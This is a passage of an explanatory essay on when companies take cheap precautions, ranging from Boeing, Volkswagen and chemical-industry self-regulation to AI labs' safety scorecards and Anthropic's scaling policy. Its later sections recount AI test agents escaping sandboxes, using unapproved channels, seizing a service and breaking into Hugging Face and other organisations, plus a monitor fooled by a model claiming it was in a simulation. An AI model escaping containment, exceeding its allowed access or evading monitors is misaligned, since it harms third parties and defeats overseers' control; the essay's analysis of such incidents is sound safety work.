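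Grounding the fleet was expensive too, so whether it was justified depends on how likely another crash was before the new software arrived. If the 15 crashes the FAA estimated had been spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of at least one in any five months would have been about 19 percent. The real chance was lower in early 2019, because Boeing had delivered only a small part of the expected fleet. Telling pilots plainly about MCAS would have cost almost nothing, however likely another crash was.

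Hindsight makes some of this evidence look stronger than it is. Investigators received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and a search that large would probably turn up a few worried emails about any aircraft, even one that never crashed. The tanker's design and the simulator test are better evidence, because Boeing had built the tanker and kept citing the test in its own documents.

Boeing's case is also hard to blame on a lack of outside pressure. A federal agency had to approve the MAX, and the buyers were airlines, expert customers who usually give aircraft makers a reason to be careful. But Southwest's contract penalised Boeing if pilots needed more training, so the customer was asking for less of this precaution, as drivers do when they want their cars to pass an emissions test.

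### Precautions that nobody ordered

Companies sometimes do more than anyone requires. In 1959 Volvo began fitting its cars with a three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin to hold both the chest and the hips. Volvo held a patent on the design but let other car makers use it for free, which protected people who bought from its rivals. A company that cared only about profit might have charged for it, though Volvo also gained a reputation for safety that helped sell its cars for decades.

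Rival car makers could copy the belt for free, yet most American cars still lacked one when a federal rule began requiring lap and shoulder belts in the front outer seats in 1968. Car makers had little reason to fit the belts because customers didn't ask for them and crash victims rarely blamed a manufacturer for leaving them out.

Johnson & Johnson's response to poisoned Tylenol is probably the most famous voluntary recall. In 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller in shops around Chicago, and seven people died. The company recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, at a cost of roughly $100 million, although all the known poisonings were in the Chicago area. It soon brought the capsules back in sealed packages, and Tylenol regained most of its lost sales within about a year.

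The recall was admirable, but Johnson & Johnson was under outside pressure. News programmes across the country were covering the deaths, customers had stopped buying the product, and the company had a valuable brand to save. It kept selling non-prescription medicines in capsules, which were easier to tamper with than solid tablets, until another woman died from a poisoned one in 1986.

Companies may not take a precaution even when it would save them money. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes a project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worked with the chemical company Dow. Dow cut its toxic emissions by 37 percent and saved $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms about similar projects, and none accepted. Some may have doubted that they would save as much, though they couldn't know without looking, or disliked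 letting a frequent critic into their plants.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

Companies that don't want government rules often offer to regulate themselves. Jennifer Nash, who has studied these arrangements, notes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. So trade associations usually adopt these codes under outside pressure, even if no law requires them.

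The American chemical industry is the best-studied example. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. In 1989 the industry's trade association had launched a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt the programme, which included more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, emergencies and transport.

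The programme had almost no way to enforce its requirements, and one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies set their own targets and graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used the toxic-release reports that federal law required from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with those expected for a plant of its size and type. This let them judge a company by how well it ran its plants, regardless of what it made.

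Members improved no faster than non-members. In some versions of the analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Companies that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to belong to the programme, perhaps because they wanted to benefit from its good reputation.

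The result makes sense if companies share the benefit of good behaviour. Suppose 180 members share the industry's reputation equally. A company that spends $1 million on cleaner plants breaks even only if the industry gains $180 million, because the other 179 companies get most of the benefit. If it doesn't spend the money, it can still display the programme's logo. Very large companies have more reason to contribute, since they get a larger share of the benefit.

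King and Lenox measured routine releases, not accidents, so Responsible Care may have helped with emergencies or plant safety in ways they couldn't detect. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). All the plants in the study had to publish their releases, whether or not they belonged to the programme.

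The industry later replaced its codes and added a security programme that outsiders check. King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes usually have impartial checks on members and some outside threat to discipline them.

### Why nuclear plants did better

American nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sends experienced staff to inspect each plant and shows the results to company executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO closely and concluded that it had made accidents much less likely.

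Besides embarrassing a careless member, INPO could take its concerns to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that it twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The power companies' mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A company that ignored INPO therefore risked losing money quickly, even without an accident.

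The nuclear companies had other reasons to cooperate. There were far fewer of them than chemical companies, and they competed less with one another because the government controlled electricity prices. A serious accident at any plant could also have turned the public against all of them. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The comparison with Responsible Care fits the view that self-regulation needs outside enforcement, but it doesn't prove it, because the two industries differ in so many ways.

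### What a safety inspection changes

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so inspected workplaces can have more injuries than others even if inspections prevent some. California's safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

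Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury compensation costs. If employers had already been taking every cheap precaution, inspectors would have had little to fix and injuries shouldn't have fallen. The researchers detected no harm to sales, credit ratings, employment or wages, which suggests that the extra precautions were affordable, although a study of this size could miss small costs.

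A larger study was less conclusive. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which workplaces with especially high injury rates to inspect. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, inspected workplaces had 4 percent fewer serious injuries over about four years, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07).

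The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer per inspection. The planned analysis probably understated the effect, because OSHA later inspected 24 percent of the workplaces that had not been selected in the lottery. But researchers who choose a method after seeing the data have more freedom to find an effect, so the smaller estimate deserves some weight. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury prevented using the planned estimate and $1,400 using the published one. These figures exclude what employers spent to comply.

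These effects are too small to support the idea that companies skip nearly every precaution until someone forces them. A 9 percent fall in injuries leaves 91 percent of them, and many of those probably had causes that an inspector couldn't see or no rule covered. But the studies don't show what employers would do with no regulator. The workplaces that OSHA didn't visit still had to obey the law, pay for insurance and allow for a possible inspection.

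OSHA is unlikely to inspect any given workplace. It is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and has the resources to visit less than 1 percent of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by sending inspectors where they were likely to prevent the most.

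### What publicity changes

A regulator with few inspectors can also increase the effect of each inspection by publicizing the violations it finds. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local news outlets and trade magazines about employers that broke safety rules and faced large fines, generally $40,000 or more, as Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* explains.

Johnson (2020) used that threshold as a natural experiment in *Regulation by Shaming*. An employer fined $41,000 probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. If other workplaces near the first employer then became safer than those near the second, the publicity was the likely reason.

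After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, other workplaces within about three miles had 73 percent fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study. A workplace that OSHA inspects has about 48 percent fewer violations at its next inspection. Because one press release reaches many employers, Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much. Injuries also fell, so employers weren't just improving their paperwork.

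Publicity led employers to improve only where they faced a threat of union action. Johnson concluded that they wanted to avoid costly responses from their workers, so customers weren't the main reason publicity worked. This fits the evidence that companies lose little reputation when they harm strangers, because workers who read about a dangerous employer nearby can demand changes, organise or leave.

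Publicity also can't replace inspections, because OSHA has nothing to announce until an inspector finds a violation. The 210-to-1 figure supports publishing what inspectors find, but it doesn't justify employing fewer inspectors.

### How regulators fail

The FAA had far more contact with Boeing than OSHA has with a typical factory, yet it approved the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing did much of the checking itself. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees act on its behalf, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. The FAA at first kept the job of approving the main safety documents covering MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing too in the months before certification.

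There are good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA would need a much larger staff to check everything itself. Delegation is also compatible with a very good safety record. From February 2009 to January 2025, no passenger jet flown by an American airline had an accident that killed more than one person.

But the employees who check a design for the FAA depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure". The engineer who asked about relying on a single sensor was one of these employees, but neither he nor anyone else at Boeing told the FAA about his concern. At least four of these employees also knew about the ten-second response in the simulator and didn't report it.

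A regulator can also come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, which political scientists call regulatory capture. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accused the FAA of this, citing cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. One case concerned lightning protection on Boeing's 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of those who replied doubted that the agency would address safety concerns, and 34 percent said fear of retribution was one reason people didn't report them. The committee's Democratic staff had political reasons to be hard on an agency under a Republican president, but the survey came from the agency itself.

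Oversight can fail even without pressure or favouritism. The FAA wrote 88 papers on particular features of the MAX and none on MCAS, partly because Boeing had given different offices separate pieces of information about MCAS. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no breach of the rules. An inspector who checks only whether a company has met each requirement can approve a dangerous design if the requirements don't cover the danger. Responsible Care's pollution code had a similar weakness because it required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. A company could have met that requirement by using less office paper.

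A company that is willing to cheat can even exploit a fixed test. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Boeing's engineers may have believed that pilots would cope with MCAS, but Volkswagen's cheating was deliberate. Better information about pollution wouldn't have changed Volkswagen's behaviour, because the people who wrote the software already knew its purpose.

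The regulators' laboratory tests missed the fraud for years. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting measuring equipment to ordinary cars and driving them on public roads. From 2017 the European Union also required new car models to undergo road tests, which are harder for software to recognise.

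## Which cheap precautions have AI companies taken, and which have they skipped?

Outsiders caught Volkswagen by testing cars that anyone could buy. They can also test AI models on the market, but much of what could go wrong at a frontier AI company happens before release, while its staff train and test models that nobody outside can use. Outsiders can fairly easily compare what the companies publish, but they usually learn what the companies do internally only after an accident.

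The table covers six well-known precautions that cost little compared with building a frontier model. It relies mainly on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, and on what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed later that year.

| Precaution | Better records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | xAI had no results on whether its models could do AI research. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral got failing grades for risk assessment |
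| Publish results and safety policies | Anthropic most fully, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no full safety framework |
| Let outsiders evaluate models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety frameworks lacked independent audits |
| Monitor models used inside the company | OpenAI and Anthropic, for coding work | Both left gaps in their monitoring of safety tests until mid-2026 |
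| Act on staff warnings | No company has a record that outsiders can check | OpenAI executives took no action on a request for better monitoring |
| Protect whistleblowers | Anthropic had the best governance grade, a B | Meta enforced an agreement not to criticise it. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no public policy |

Google DeepMind is Google's AI division, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, and Mistral is French. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them.

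The leading companies do at least part of most of these things, though no law made them start, which is evidence against the claim that companies skip nearly every precaution until someone forces them. But the table can credit a company with a precaution that it carries out poorly, and the quality of outside evaluation varies especially widely. Outside evaluation is most useful when the evaluator can see confidential material and publish an unfavourable verdict. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, that report relied on a survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

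### How the scorecard works

For the summer 2026 edition of the index, the institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public documents, test results and a questionnaire they sent to the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F, weighting the indicators as they thought right. The final score is an average on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

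Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Each company's lowest or joint-lowest grade was in "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of very capable AI, and none got more than a D+ in that category.

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. If all seven experts graded all six areas and every grade counted equally, raising three or four of the 42 grades by one step would have closed the gap. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed.

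Companies also score higher on the index for communicating. The four that didn't answer the questionnaire (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) got the four lowest scores. Careless companies may be less likely to answer, but experts also can't give credit for a precaution they haven't heard of. Two of the 37 indicators have more to do with the Future of Life Institute's own projects than with safety work: whether a company answered the questionnaire, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. The institute says it wants the index to put reputational pressure on companies.

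A more serious weakness is that the experts could grade only what companies had disclosed. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, OpenAI had just taken the lead in risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Some OpenAI staff had already seen an AI agent get around the restrictions of its test environment, but no outside expert could have known that.

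Other scorecards avoid this problem because they are based on tests of the models themselves. The nonprofit FAR.AI began ranking models' safeguards in July 2026 and found a hundredfold gap between them, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). But such a ranking covers only finished models, so it would also have missed what happened in OpenAI's tests.

### Earlier promises and shorter tests

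In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. They promised to test models before release, with help from outside experts, and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on these commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

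Wang and her colleagues, too, could score only what companies had made public. A zero for protecting model weights may mean that a company had poor security, or that it withheld the details to avoid helping thieves. But the companies had chosen these promises themselves, and they could easily have told the public in general terms how they were keeping them.

Reports from the next two years suggested that companies were also spending less time testing models. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers of OpenAI's models had been given only days, while one GPT-4 tester had been given six months. OpenAI replied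 that automation had made its tests more efficient. Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025.

A shorter test may be just as good, since software can now do in hours what testers once did by hand. The complaint that testing was cut short is more convincing when it comes from the testers, who know what they had to leave out. The case for publishing the safety report on time is simpler. Google had to write the report anyway, and one that appears weeks after the release comes too late to help anyone judge beforehand whether the release is wise.

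### OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence about precautions inside an AI company comes from an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

People at OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. Most of the account below comes from two documents OpenAI published on August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The e-mails come from a New York Times investigation, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

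1. Months before the break-in, two employees e-mailed top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new precautions followed.
2. OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the safeguards it uses on its products. It also ran them without its chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check the reasoning a model writes out as it works.
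3. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
4. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using the same channel, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
5. On July 5, after a service the agents were using had crashed, security staff found that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.
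6. By the next day agents were back on the internet. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI didn't notice anything until another alarm on July 19.

Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

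At least three groups at OpenAI had seen part of the problem before July: the employees who wrote the e-mails, the team that noticed the agents in May, and the staff on call in June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know that the agents had been communicating, or what that meant. GM's engineers had lost track of the ignition switch in much the same way. GM took years to connect the information it had, while OpenAI had about six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in.

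### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI gave a good reason for switching off its usual safeguards. Some of them block dangerous requests, so with them on, a model that is very good at hacking would still do badly on a hacking test. The company then wouldn't know how much protection the model needed before release. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute also switch off such safeguards for this kind of test.

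This reason doesn't explain the missing monitors, because a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm doesn't affect a model's score. OpenAI already had monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. It said it had historically focused more on coding than on research. That does little to justify the gap, since a test that encourages a model to hack seems a particularly good place for a monitor.

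OpenAI also pointed out that it had tested the isolated environment, and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. Nobody could have fixed those flaws in advance, but engineers add a second layer of protection because the first may have flaws they haven't found. By July 7, OpenAI knew that agents had already escaped the environment.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who thinks the problem is wider than one company. Chan said models inside AI companies often haven't gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." If he is right, the models outsiders know least about may also have the fewest protections.

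### What was obvious at the time?

Monitoring the tests meets all the conditions for an obvious precaution. OpenAI knew about monitoring because it was using it elsewhere, and employees had asked for better monitoring. It takes computing power, but the expense is small compared with the harm that a capable hacking agent could do to other companies. This judgment depends little on hindsight, because the e-mails and the existing monitors both predate the accident.

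Some caution about the e-mails is still reasonable, because a company with thousands of employees receives many warnings and reporters look for the ones that came true. If executives had heard a hundred equally worrying complaints that year, we couldn't expect them to have picked out this one. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on problems that people report, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). But the reported answer to the employees was that the tests had to move quickly, not that they were mistaken or that other problems mattered more.

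Passing on what the team saw in May would have taken almost no effort. The importance of what they saw was probably less clear at the time, because AI models cheat on tests fairly often and researchers get used to it. This may be the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA, though OpenAI has published too little about what its staff were thinking to confirm it. An agent on the internet without permission is harder to dismiss than ordinary cheating, since the isolated environment was mainly meant to keep agents off the internet.

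The decision on June 27 is harder to judge. Suppose a week's pause would have cost $5 million in delayed work, and a break-in at another company would have done $100 million of harm. By Hand's rule, the pause was worth making if it lowered the chance of a break-in by more than 5 percentage points. The alarm concerned activity inside OpenAI's own research network, so someone on call could honestly have put the chance lower than that. Such a low estimate would have been harder to defend on July 7, after agents had taken control of a service that was supposed to help contain them.

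Restarting the tests then, without monitors, was the second-worst of these decisions, after the lack of monitors itself. OpenAI first made several repairs, which closed the routes it had found, and staff may have thought they had fixed the cause. But they had no good way to see whether the agents would find other routes. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, two days after the restart (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the break-in, although an internal research model did most of it. Nobody has shown that the release date influenced the decision to restart, but the timing fits the hurry that executives had described to the two employees.

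Another easy step was to tell the agents clearly what they must not do. In early experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that agents attacked systems outside the test less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the written instructions and supporting software that its products use. Few people would have predicted such a large effect, so this step was less obvious than monitoring.

### Anthropic's search through its own tests

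On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching its records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. On July 27 Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach, and on July 30 it published its findings.

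Claude could reach the internet without escaping, because some of its test environments had a working connection. This was the result of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that had built the environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. As in OpenAI's tests, the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its public models were off.

Anthropic said it would have helped to check every possible internet connection before the tests began, watch the tests as they ran, and read the records more carefully afterwards. Checking that a sealed environment is sealed is one of the most obvious precautions and takes little time, and OpenAI had tested its own environment. But there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic had warned about this gap, or that staff had noticed something wrong and carried on, so its failure looks more like an oversight than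 OpenAI's does.

Dividing the work between two companies probably made the mistake easier to miss, because each could assume that the other had checked. Irregular was also testing OpenAI's models, and on July 29 it told OpenAI that a faulty setup had let one of them attack a real website (OpenAI, 2026). So two competing companies had relied on the same contractor, and neither had caught the mistake. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

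Spot checks can easily miss incidents this rare. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Reading a random 1 percent of the records would have given about a 6 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards.

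The same document shows that Anthropic had been spending heavily on security. In April it began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused development of most new features. "What this work missed was evaluations", the company wrote, especially those that contractors ran. Since Anthropic took an expensive precaution and missed a cheap one, cost can't be the whole explanation. Both companies took more care where they had more to lose. Anthropic's expensive work protected its own models and its customers' data, while an unsealed test mainly endangered third parties. OpenAI had put its best safeguards on its products and its coding agents.

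Organisations with no product to sell can make this kind of mistake too. In late July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran hacking tests with the internet deliberately switched on and didn't tell the models how they could use it. Models from OpenAI and another company then took actions online that went beyond the test. The institute's monitoring detected this three days after the tests began, and staff contained it within about an hour. In OpenAI's own case, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alarm exposed them. The two cases differ in many ways, but they suggest that an organisation can limit the damage from a setup mistake if it monitors its models.

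### How the companies responded

Both companies told the public about their mistakes within days of finding them. OpenAI gets less credit because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, so the source might have come out anyway. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the organisations it reached hadn't noticed. It could probably have kept them secret for a while, although the contractor knew about them. Reporters and officials were also watching closely for this kind of accident after OpenAI's announcement.

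In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first review had missed. To check for others, it had searched about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had described the incidents as mainly operational failures in which the models attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The first explanation made Anthropic's models look better, which is a good reason not to leave such investigations to the company alone.

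Both companies brought in outsiders. OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, study about 1,300 records of its agents' actions and written reasoning. METR called this "an excellent precedent". But OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13, and they concentrated on the agents' behaviour. That week did not include the executives' reply to the e-mails, the sighting in May, the decision on June 27 or most of the response on July 5 and 6. The public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI and from employees who spoke to reporters. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend.

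OpenAI was fairly frank in its own documents. It conceded in the technical report that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post it changed "could" to "should". Forlini noted that OpenAI still hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents, which matters because clearer instructions might have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI also announced several changes, besides pausing some of its training:

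- Chain-of-thought monitors must now cover all training by trial and error and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.
- The most serious alarms go to staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.
- New rules will set out who must respond to an alarm, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.
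- Tests that carry more risk will run in environments with more than one barrier between the agents and the internet.

The 30-minute rule may be the most valuable change because it shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to continue, who now have to show that the alarm is false. On June 27, the test continued because nobody on call saw a need to stop it. The night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Thiokol similarly felt they had to prove that the shuttle would fail. It is unclear whether staff will follow the new rule when a release is due.

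Anthropic built a program that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the test and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the exercise can be solved, state what is off limits and monitor the test as it runs. These steps are inexpensive, and both companies could have taken nearly all of them a year earlier.

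It is less certain how well the new monitors will work. OpenAI estimated that its current ones would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it. Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents and found that its new blocking program would reliably catch such behaviour. But a separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this claim as true.

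## Have AI companies slowed down when their own rules or warnings called for it?

Most of the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made after the break-ins were inexpensive, because a monitor can run while the work continues. Postponing a training run or a release is far more expensive, because the company still has to pay its staff and its computing bills, and its rivals can use the time to pull ahead. Companies therefore find it much harder to keep a promise to wait than a promise to run a test.

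### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, and described the safeguards a model would need after crossing them. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if those safeguards weren't ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that later adopted similar frameworks.

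The pledge had an exception from the start, and Anthropic later widened it. The 2023 version let the company loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding.

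Anthropic also changed some of its other rules around the time they started to matter. Anthropic's (2026) version history shows that in 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025 it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from a security standard, the same month it first applied that standard to a model. On February 10, 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace a junior researcher, but said this ability was getting hard to rule out with confidence. A model that reached that threshold would have required a written case that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after the decision.

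Each change has a reasonable explanation. Anthropic said, for instance, that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. It also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although its rules didn't require one. But a company has the strongest reason to rewrite one of its own rules when following it is about to become expensive.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that the strictest safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that no one could yet protect model weights against the most capable government hackers. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped alone, less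 responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and release | No promise to pause |
| How far ahead the policy specifies safeguards | Two levels beyond current abilities | One level |
| Protecting model weights from governments | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
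| A written case that the risks of automated AI research are acceptable | Required once a model could replace a junior researcher | A similar case recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had and added two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will grade itself on but has not firmly committed to meeting. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it is going ahead. They also cover models used only inside the company if they add significant risk. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a lot from the published report.

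An appendix to the policy reverses the old exception for competitors. Previously, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it promises weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, if the cost is comparable. That condition excludes the most expensive precautions, including long delays.

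Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May, but none of the revisions restored the pledge. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly adjusted the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

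### A broken promise or an honest correction?

Critics of the change argue that the old pledge made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. If Anthropic instead publishes a report in which it calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is going ahead, that is unlikely to have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken them too, perhaps without publishing anything extra in return. Anthropic could also have kept some less demanding promises, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval for releasing very capable models.

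Defenders of the change reply that the old pledge was weaker than it looked. Because crossing a threshold would have required a pause, Anthropic had a reason to decide that it hadn't crossed one, so the rule could have made it less honest about danger. They argue that under the new policy it can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has made a similar argument. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They would rather the company admit its constraints openly than make a promise it wouldn't keep.

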